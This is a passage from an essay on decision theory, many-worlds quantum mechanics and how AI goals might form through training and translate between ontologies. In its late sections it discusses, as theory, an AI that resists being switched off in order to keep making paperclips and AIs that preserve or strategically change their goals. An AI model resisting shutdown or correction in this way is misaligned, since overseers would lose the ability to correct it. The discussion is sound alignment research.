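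*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post that recommends giving up the axiom, describes a different scheme, for an agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind. Suppose the agent starts with a contract for the sure 1. Before the split, it pays 0.02 to swap the contract for the coin. After the split, the successor with the choice pays another 0.02 to swap back. The successors in the two branches end up with 2.38 and 0.96. Without the trades, they would have had 2.4 and 1.

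Neither scheme requires the trader to collect money in one branch and spend it in another, so the impossibility of doing this in many worlds doesn't protect the agent. The trader takes 0.02 before the split, so all of the trader's successors have it, and the second fee is extra profit for one of them. In a collapse theory, too, the trader must arrange to profit whichever outcome occurs, without relying on income from outcomes that don't occur.

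If no trader turns up, the agent changes its plan and gets a future worth 1.56 by its earlier standard, when it could have had 1.592. It is worse off by that standard even though nobody has taken anything from it.

### Keeping lost branches in the accounts

The agent avoids these losses if its successor keeps counting the branch that holds 2.4. The successor then still values the coin at 1.592 and the sure 1 at 1.56, so it tosses the coin without anyone binding it, and a trader can't sell the agent a commitment to toss.

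There is a similar strategy for a single world, but it is harder to defend. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and considers only what is still possible at each choice. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that the agent can drop the second requirement and keep the first. The agent then picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, which Edward McClennen called resolute choice. The alternative is sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts its later preferences and plans around them, as the agent that paid for the binding did. The post originally claimed that sophisticated choosers were safe from exploitation too, but it was corrected after prompting from Elliott Thornley and now says that they can pay for something they could have kept for free.

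The trouble with resolute choice in a single world is that the agent may have to act against its present preference because of something that might have happened but didn't. Under many worlds, the successor who tosses the coin is acting on its present preference about real things, because the branch with 2.4 exists and the successor still wants the branches to be less unequal. Gustafsson treats the choice as one between the sure 1 and the coin, but this successor is choosing between "1 here and 2.4 there" and "the coin here and 2.4 there", and its ranking of those two futures never changes.

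In a comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Scott Garrabrant says that every argument he knows for utility functions assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once an observation has ruled them out. Someone who believes in collapse can reply that those worlds never became real. A believer in many worlds thinks the excluded branches are real, and must decide whether to keep caring about them. Carroll, for example, thinks of the people in them as separate from himself. An agent can sincerely hold either attitude, but the inequality-averse agent is safe from the trader only if it has the same attitude when it chooses its plans and when it carries them out.

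To keep the accounts, the successor must know roughly what the other branch contains. If that branch held 1 instead of 2.4, the sure 1 would be worth 1 and the coin only about 0.93, so the successor should turn down the coin. A swindler could therefore change its decision by lying about a branch it cannot inspect. A reliable record of what was at stake before the split would protect it against this particular lie, but a weight-linear agent ordinarily needs no such record.

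The accounts also grow with every split, which makes the agent's attitude harder to notice. Suppose that the branch with the choice now has only 1% of the total weight the agent counts, and that the rest has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The whole future then has a value of 0.80100 with the sure 1, 0.80152 with the quantum coin, and 0.80154 with the same gamble decided by a digit of pi. If the agent counted only its own branch, the coin would be worth 0.96 and the digit 1.2. An agent that includes enough lost branches thus hardly cares which device decides, much as the agent that takes the square root of a very large total hardly cares about risk. Consistent accounting keeps this agent safe from exploitation, but also makes it act almost like a weight-linear agent that values each branch by a slightly concave function.

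### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

Even if a trader could exploit certain preferences, we need a further reason to think that capable AI systems won't have them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects all three premises of an argument that AI systems roughly as capable as humans will behave as if they maximised expected utility. The premises are that anyone who violates one of the theorem's four conditions is open to a guaranteed loss, that such systems will not be open to guaranteed losses, and that knowing they maximise expected utility would help people predict what they do.

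The claim about guaranteed losses is weakest for continuity, the condition about mixing a better outcome with a worse one. Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. At most, one can show that the agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the worse outcome, and just as much to avoid a 1% risk or any smaller one. An agent that wanted no branch to contain a disaster would treat branch weight the same way, paying as much to remove the disaster from a trillionth of the future as from a tenth. This is extravagant, but the agent gets something it wants for its money. Bales adds that such an agent needn't give £100 to everyone who promises it an infinite reward, since it can consider whether the promise is true and whether the £100 would do more elsewhere.

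Those who expect AI to avoid exploitation reason that developers will work hard to make their systems capable, and that exploitable preferences make systems less capable. Bales replies that some successful institutions are exploitable. Three members of a company board can each have orderly preferences and still produce circular ones by majority vote, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because the losses are rare or smaller than the benefits. An exploitable preference does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to profit from it and is able to. Most real exploitation uses other means, such as fraud, threats or a better understanding of the stock market. Satisfying the four conditions does not protect against these.

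Satisfying them also takes effort that could go into other abilities, and exact expected utility calculations are intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. An AI that is designing its successor may have another reason to leave its preferences alone. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can remove the cycle only by giving the successor a preference it doesn't share. A successor that preferred A to C would give up resources to exchange C for A, which the original AI considers worse.

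Bales accepts the weaker claim that the effort to build capable systems will push them towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they meet often and in which exploitation is a serious danger. How this bears on branch-sensitive agents depends on how they treat lost branches. Much everyday chance is quantum, so an agent that compares branches when it plans and forgets the lost ones after each split would often abandon its plans, and others might learn to profit from that. This would put pressure on the agent to change, which it could do by becoming weight-linear or by continuing to take lost branches into account. The need to avoid exploitation doesn't favour either remedy, but limits on computation favour weight-linearity, because forgetting the other branches takes less computation than keeping track of them.

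The premise that expected utility helps with prediction fails because any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may have wanted each fruit at the time it had it, in which case it wasn't exploited. *On The Independence Axiom* makes the same objection to independence, which nobody can violate if the description of an outcome may include anything. Including the other branches in an outcome is less suspicious, because they are part of the quantum state the agent believes in. But someone who knows only that an AI maximises expected utility can't tell whether its utility function applies to single branches or to all of them together. Bales concludes that predictions have to start from some knowledge of what the AI wants.

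An AI can also avoid exploitation without having preferences about the whole world. A chess program that considers only legal moves plays far better than any human and never tries to win by taking over the tournament's computers. A trading program could aim to copy a successful trader's choices whenever they are legal and otherwise make no trade. Its utility function would then apply to its own actions, so it could maximise expected utility without trying to make as much money as possible by any means. An agent can even leave some options unranked, provided it refuses any action that would complete a losing series with its earlier ones. An AI could therefore have firm preferences about what happens in its own branch and no preference between an equal and an unequal spread across branches, and nobody could drain its money by exploiting the missing preference.

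## What training and a changed picture of physics would do to an AI's goals

An AI can avoid exploitation whether it is weight-linear or branch-sensitive, so anyone predicting which it will be has to start from how it acquired its goals.

Assuming nothing about an AI's goals doesn't settle whether it would be weight-linear, because the answer depends on what counts as an outcome. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a random utility function, which gives each of a finite list of outcomes a utility between 0 and 1. This method favours no outcome in advance and excludes no range of functions. If the outcomes are whole futures, they might include good lives in every branch, good lives in none, and good lives in branches with half the total weight. A weight-linear agent must place the mixed future exactly midway between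 the other two, and a random function has zero probability of placing it there. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, the mixed future comes within 0.05 of the midpoint about one time in ten. But if the outcomes are events inside a single branch, and the agent averages over branches as it would over chances, every random function makes it weight-linear.

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but doubts the argument that optimisation would force any sufficiently capable agent to do so. In any case, developers train an AI rather than choosing its goals at random.

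### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program scores what an AI does and adjusts the AI so that high-scoring acts become more likely. The program runs inside a branch and receives no scores from other branches. Suppose an AI scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the spin of an electron whose "up" branch has weight 2/3. Always answering "up" scores 2/3 on average, and always answering "down" scores 1/3. After 10,000 rounds, branches in which 64.7% to 68.7% of results were "up" hold about 99.998% of the weight, and training favours "up" in all of them. In branches where most results were "down", the same program trains the AI to answer "down", but the total weight of these branches is minute.

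Greaves gives an evolutionary version of this argument. She asks why an Everettian should care more about heavy branches, and the only answer she finds is that people who neglected their successors in heavy branches have no descendants there now. She adds that not caring about weight is consistent. People with that attitude will tend to die out in the heavy branches, but this won't bother them because they don't care more about a branch for being heavy.

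Training discourages some unusual attitudes to branching. *One world versus many* (Kent 2009) lists several ways to value a branching future other than by its weighted average. A "future self elitist" cares mainly about the best branch. A "future self democrat" imagines a vote among all the successors, weighted by branch. A "median utilitarian" looks at the middle branch, with half the weight doing at least as well and half at least as badly. Given a choice between a sure 1 and a quantum gamble that pays 10 with weight 0.4 and otherwise nothing, the median utilitarian takes the sure 1, because the gamble's median result is 0. But the gamble pays 4 on average, so training that repeats the task will teach the agent to gamble.

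The agent may learn this while still caring about the median. Over 1,000 rounds, gambling yields a total of about 4,000 in the median branch, while the sure payments yield 1,000. A median utilitarian that cares about the total will therefore gamble from the start, as a weight-linear agent would. The two agents disagree only about a gamble so large that the other gambles cannot average it out, and training contains few of those.

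The source of the randomness also matters. Training programs commonly use pseudo-random numbers, which software computes from a starting number called a seed, so the seed determines all the later numbers. Suppose an AI controls a drug factory and receives 0.01 for each dose it makes, up to a maximum of 1. One machine reliably makes 60 doses, while another makes 200 or none with equal odds. An AI that applies the limit in each branch values the reliable machine at 0.6 and the risky one at 0.5. A different AI might apply the limit to the weighted average of doses over all branches. If a pseudo-random number controls the risky machine, it makes either 200 doses in every branch or none in any, so this AI also values it at 0.5 and chooses the reliable one, and nobody could tell the two AIs apart by their choices.

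The two AIs choose differently when a quantum device controls the risky machine, provided that they know this and believe in many worlds. The weighted average is then 100 doses, so the second AI values the risky machine at 1 and chooses it. The training program still scores each branch separately and gives this choice only 0.5 on average, so training will discourage the choice, but only weakly. It takes about 100 such choices to distinguish a gap of 0.1 clearly from luck (two standard errors), and if one task in a thousand involves a known quantum gamble, that means about 100,000 tasks. The AI might also learn to avoid quantum gambles only in factories, and keep its attitude to larger ones.

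A random seed taken from electrical noise complicates this, because it may differ between branches. An AI that knew where the seed came from could treat the whole task as a quantum gamble, while one that didn't would treat the result as unknown but the same in every branch.

### Why heavy branches should be the ones we see

The training argument relies on the fact that branches with ordinary frequencies hold nearly all the weight. Kent objects that Everettians haven't explained why anyone should therefore expect to be in such a branch, or why our own evolutionary history looks typical under the Born rule.

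In one of his thought experiments, pressing a red button on a machine deletes the universe and creates two successors, identical except that the machine has printed a 0 on its tape in one and a 1 in the other. Neither successor has any weight. After many presses, every possible sequence of digits is on a tape somewhere. People whose tape is 70% zeros may conclude that 0 has a weight of 0.7, and that anyone with a very different tape lives in a branch too light to matter. People whose tape is 20% zeros will conclude that 0 has a weight of 0.2, and dismiss the first group for the same reason. Both groups wrongly believe they have confirmed their theories.

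An AI trained in this multiverse would learn to bet on whichever digit was more common on its own tape. Training can therefore explain why an AI's bets match the record in its branch, but not why that record follows the Born rule.

Many worlds includes weights, but Kent argues that their existence isn't enough. The beings who run his multiverse could write 0.7 in the sky of one successor and 0.3 in the sky of the other, and the numbers would be mere decoration. He also distinguishes a reason to care more about some successors from a reason to expect to be one of them. In one version, each press secretly creates three copies of the universe with a 0 for every one with a 1. In another, it creates one of each but makes every experience in the 0 universe three times as intense. Either arrangement might justify caring three times as much about what happens after a 0. But most inhabitants see zeros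 about three quarters of the time in the first version and about half the time in the second, however intense their experiences are.

Rubin (2009), in *Explanation, Evolution and Subjective Probability in Everett Quantum Mechanics with Positive Preclusion*, accepts a similar criticism and responds by changing the theory. Everyone agrees that outcomes with zero weight don't occur, and Rubin proposes that outcomes with weight below some tiny positive threshold don't occur either. If the evolution of creatures with expectations far from the Born rule has less weight than this, no such creatures exist. Nor would a device that had learned the wrong frequencies from a long enough run of measurements. Rubin regards this as a new theory, which could be refuted by observing an outcome of sufficiently low weight.

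This proposal has trouble with complete records of results. In 100 measurements of the electron with the 2/3 branch, even the most likely sequence has a weight of (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. With enough measurements, every complete sequence falls below any fixed threshold, yet the experimenter still sees one of them. The rule therefore has to apply to broad descriptions, such as the proportion of "ups", and someone has to specify which descriptions qualify.

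Kent's criticism is serious for anyone who wants to derive probability from the quantum state. It matters less for predicting how an AI will turn out, because developers already expect future measurements to follow the Born rule, as past ones have. But they can't claim that selection by weight shows that weight-linear values are correct.

### Two species

Kent also suggests that selection could favour different attitudes to risk depending on whether there is one world or many. Two species start with equal populations. Every year, each can take a quantum gamble that is equally likely to wipe it out or treble its numbers. Species A always refuses the gamble and species B always takes it. If only one outcome of each gamble occurs, the probability that B has died out after ten years is 1,023 in 1,024. If many worlds is true, B survives in branches with 1/1,024 of the total weight, where its population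 is 59,049 times its original size. Averaged over all branches by weight, B then has about 58 times as many members as A.

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from one's existence as an observer. Kent says that if such reasoning is legitimate here, someone alive in the tenth year should expect to belong to A if collapse is true and B if many worlds is true. A species could then learn something about physics from its own attitude to risk.

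The contrast depends on using a different method of counting for each theory, and the two sides agree once they use the same one. A believer in collapse could give extra credence to possibilities that contain more people, which makes the odds of belonging to B 58 to 1 again. A believer in many worlds could first use the weights to judge which branch they are likely to be in, and only then ask which species they belong to. They would conclude that they almost certainly belong to A.

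Neither species needs to care about other branches either. A would decline the gamble and B would accept it even if the result depended on a digit of pi, which is the same in every branch. Developers who look at which of their systems survived a series of such gambles will, in nearly all branches, measured by weight, find the ones that refused to risk everything. This selects for ordinary caution whether or not many worlds is true.

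Kent suspects that humans haven't evolved a coherent strategy of either kind. He compares caring for quantum successors with caring for children and grandchildren. Parents may divide an estate equally or according to need, and people usually care more about near descendants than distant ones without following any formula. Evolution "equipped us to muddle through", and Kent sees no reason to think it did better with branches. Language models first learn by predicting human writing, which includes both Yudkowsky's advice to carry on as normal and plans to split the timeline, so they probably start with the same muddle.

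Researchers could test whether a model is sensitive to branching by comparing its answers about quantum coins with its answers about digits of pi. They would need to repeat the questions while telling the model to assume collapse, since its answers might depend only on the word "quantum". If a stable difference disappeared under that instruction, it would suggest that branching affects at least what the model says.

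### Translating a goal

An AI may acquire a goal while it has one ontology, or model of what exists, and later adopt a different ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an AI trained in classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the AI switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell how good a state is.

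De Blanc proposes a method for models with a finite number of states. In each model, one set of tables gives the probability of moving between states when the agent takes a particular action, and another table gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's possible actions and observations are the same in the old model and the new one. The method then works as follows:

1. Choose a translation φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and another translation that goes from old states to new ones.
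2. Translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the result back. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly. Do the same in the other direction.
3. Compare the observations that the two models predict for corresponding states.
4. Add up the mismatches, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Search for the pair of translations with the smallest total.
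5. Set the utility of each new state to the average of the old utilities, using the probabilities that φ gives.

If φᵢₛ is the probability that new state s translates into old state i, the final step is

U(s) = Σ φᵢₛ U(i)

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the search matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, it would now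 give the fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

For a simple quantum measurement, the method produces a weight-linear agent. The old model has two possible states after the measurement, "up" and "down", one of which occurs at random. The new model has a single state that contains both, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. It assigns each observation its Born-rule probability. To match these predictions, φ has to map the new state to "up" with probability 2/3 and to "down" with probability 1/3. The new state's utility is then 2/3 of the utility of "up" plus 1/3 of the utility of "down".

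This depends on the last step, which treats a state containing both results as uncertainty about which one is real. An AI could use a different rule there, such as one that penalizes inequality between branches, and its predictions would be just as accurate. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. But it shows how an AI could become weight-linear because its designers used ordinary averages to translate its goal, even if nobody had considered branches.

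### As many diamonds as possible

More generally, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* advises continuing to value things after discovering what they are made of. Its example is people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. By default, they should value the motion as they used to value the warmth. Arbital presents this as a recommendation about values, and accepts that people who decided warmth was never real and stopped caring about it would be consistent too.

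Applied to chance, the advice favours weight-linearity. Someone who discovers that a 2/3 probability of a good result was really a good result in 2/3 of the branch weight should use the weight as they had used the probability. But they may also have cared about how much good exists, which now includes the good in every branch. The same advice then implies that they should value a total over branches, which can conflict with weight-linearity. Arbital describes a similar case in which people had valued the "heat" of fires and of chilli peppers as one thing. Once they learn that these are physically different, the default no longer settles what they should value.

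LessWrong's *ontology identification* describes an AI with a goal that looks much simpler. The AI tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. An AI that maximises the expected number of these atoms has to count them and take an average. If many worlds is true, it could count the atoms in each branch and then average over the branches. Or it could multiply each branch's count by the branch's weight, add the results, and average only over its uncertainty about the whole quantum state. Both methods give the same result because the goal is proportional to the number of atoms. They would give different results if the AI took the square root of the count or capped it.

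Other readings of "as many diamonds as possible" are branch-sensitive. For example, an AI might have to choose between a factory that would produce 10 tonnes of diamond in every branch and one that would produce 60 tonnes in branches with a tenth of the total weight and none elsewhere. The first factory has the larger weighted total, 10 tonnes against 6, but an AI that wants the largest possible amount in any single branch prefers the second. An AI that counts every branch as a complete universe needs to know how many branches each factory would lead to, and physics gives no definite number.

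*Ontology identification* says that nobody has a formula for rebinding a utility function in this way, and that the choice can involve values as well as facts. An AI that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. It could ask its programmers if it can still identify them in its new picture of the world. If that picture includes branches, it should ask early, because programmers in different branches might later give different answers.

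The article also describes what could happen if the AI never translates its goal. In its example, the AI can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When this AI sees the results of quantum experiments, its best explanation is that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and we can't predict what it would do in ours.

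With branches, the corresponding failure would be harmless. Take an AI whose utility function applies only to futures with one outcome, and which gives every branching future the same value k. If its credence in many worlds is c, it values an act at

(1 − c) Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) + ck

The last term is the same for every act, so as long as c is below 1, the AI ranks its options as if collapse were certain. A weight-linear agent ranks them the same way. The failure is harmless because the theory the AI still cares about makes the same predictions as the one it ignores.

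### Caring about computations

An AI could also have a goal that doesn't refer to physical objects. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory of agents with such goals in late 2021, according to AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes an agent whose hypotheses cover both physical states and computations. Different hypotheses may use entirely different physical ontologies. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out. The agent's goal concerns those computations, so it can keep the goal when its picture of physics changes.

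In *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism*, a finite set Γ lists every conceivable combination of results for the computations the agent cares about, and a physical history picks out the combinations consistent with it. In a small example, the only relevant computation is the agent's own program, which receives the input "up" or "down" and outputs "left" or "right", so there are four conceivable combinations. If the universe runs the program only on "up" and it outputs "left", two combinations remain, because its output on "down" could still be either. If the universe also runs it on "down", one remains. If the universe never runs the program, all four remain.

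*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies infra-Bayesian physicalism to an agent and its environment that evolve together without collapse. The Born rule gives the probabilities for each observable, or measurable quantity, but the agent assumes nothing about how the values of different observables are correlated. It also doesn't assign probabilities to its own choice of policy. The bridge transform then determines what the agent should believe about which copies of itself exist, each having made different observations. The post describes the result as a form of many-worlds interpretation.

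The agent thus uses branch weights in its beliefs, while its values concern which computations run. Running exactly the same computation twice counts no more than running it once. But a person who has seen "up" and a person who has seen "down" are different computations, and the agent could add up their welfare or want only one of them to be happy. So it seems an agent could follow the Born rule in its beliefs and still be branch-sensitive.

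### Four kinds of goal

The goal of getting a high reward in the current training episode is unlikely to become branch-sensitive when an AI translates its goals into a new picture of physics. De Blanc points out that a goal defined by an agent's own observations survives a change of ontology, because the possible observations stay the same. AIXI, an idealised agent with such a goal, considers hypotheses that each predict the rewards and observations it will receive, so it handles branching as it handles chance. De Blanc finds such goals unsatisfactory, since people who build an AI usually want it to change the world rather than its reward signal. An AI that wanted only its own reward would still be weight-linear, unless it also cared about the rewards of its other successors, for instance by wanting at least one of them to get a perfect score.

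The other three goals are to have as many units of some resource as possible, to have up to 100 units, and to keep one particular instance of the AI running. In the table, the AI chooses between a safe plan that gives 60 units and a quantum coin flip that gives 200 units on heads but gives nothing and destroys the AI on tails.

| Goal | If it applies inside each branch | If it applies to all branches together |
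|---|---|---|
| Unlimited units | Coin (100 against 60) | Coin (100 against 60) |
| Up to 100 units | Safe plan (0.6 against 0.5) | Coin (1 against 0.6) |
| This instance survives | Safe plan (1 against 0.5) | Indifferent (one survivor is enough) |

An AI that wants unlimited resources, and values them in proportion to their amount, is weight-linear on either reading. Extreme outcomes may still make it behave strangely. Kent gives the example of a branch with weight 10⁻²⁵ and utility −10³⁰, which lowers the weighted average by 100,000. If there are branches of weight 2⁻ⁿ and utility −3ⁿ for every large whole number n, the average isn't finite. He expects real agents to ignore events below some weight and hope that the result is close enough. But an agent that believes in collapse and has the same utilities has the same problem with tiny probabilities, so this isn't branch-sensitivity.

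The goal with a limit is the one most likely to go wrong. A hospital that asks for 100 doses needs them in its own branch. An AI that applied the limit to the average over all branches would consider the order filled if the hospital got no doses in one branch and 200 in another of equal weight. If it also counted branches that separated long ago, it might decide that they already contained enough doses and make none. Designers who limit a goal to make an AI less ambitious would need the limit to apply within each branch.

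How an AI treats its survival across branches depends on whether it values survival for its own sake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that resists being switched off because it could then make no more paperclips. If this AI values paperclips in proportion to the weight of the branch they are in, it will value its survival the same way, since it can't make any in a branch where it no longer exists. An AI that values survival for its own sake has to decide whether surviving in one branch is enough. If it already runs as many instances, it might be content to lose some of them, and might extend this attitude to branches. But an instance in another branch can't take over a lost instance's work, as one in the same branch could.

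Other attitudes to survival make an AI's choices depend on how far ahead it plans. Kent describes someone who receives money for each unit of time they spend in a dangerous radiation field. If the risk of death is 0.02% per second, an AI that looks only at its median branch will agree to each additional second, because it will almost certainly survive it. But it will refuse to commit to a full hour, because it would survive in only 48.7% of the branches by weight. Whether it enters the field therefore depends on whether training taught it to plan by the second or by the hour.

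### Whether the AI would keep its new goal

Whichever way an AI translates its goal, it will usually want to keep the result. A weight-linear AI deciding whether to start caring about equality between branches would judge the change by its current goal, expect to achieve less of that goal, and refuse. An AI that already cares about equality has the same reason not to become weight-linear.

Miller and colleagues argue that dealings with other agents can change this. An AI might better achieve its present goal by adopting a different one if others can at least partly observe its utility function and will treat it differently as a result. For example, an AI that changes itself to hate giving in to blackmail may receive fewer threats. Miller and colleagues also think intense competition could lead AIs to converge on almost the same utility function, one suited to influencing their rivals.

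An AI's rivals are in its own branch. If it gives up resources there to benefit other branches, as in a trade with agents it will never meet, it will tend to lose ground to competitors that don't, unless other agents in its branch reward it for doing so. Preferring one random device over another takes very few resources when both are available. Competition could therefore remove the kinds of branch-sensitivity that use a lot of resources and leave the others in place, where they would become apparent only when an AI faced a very large quantum gamble.
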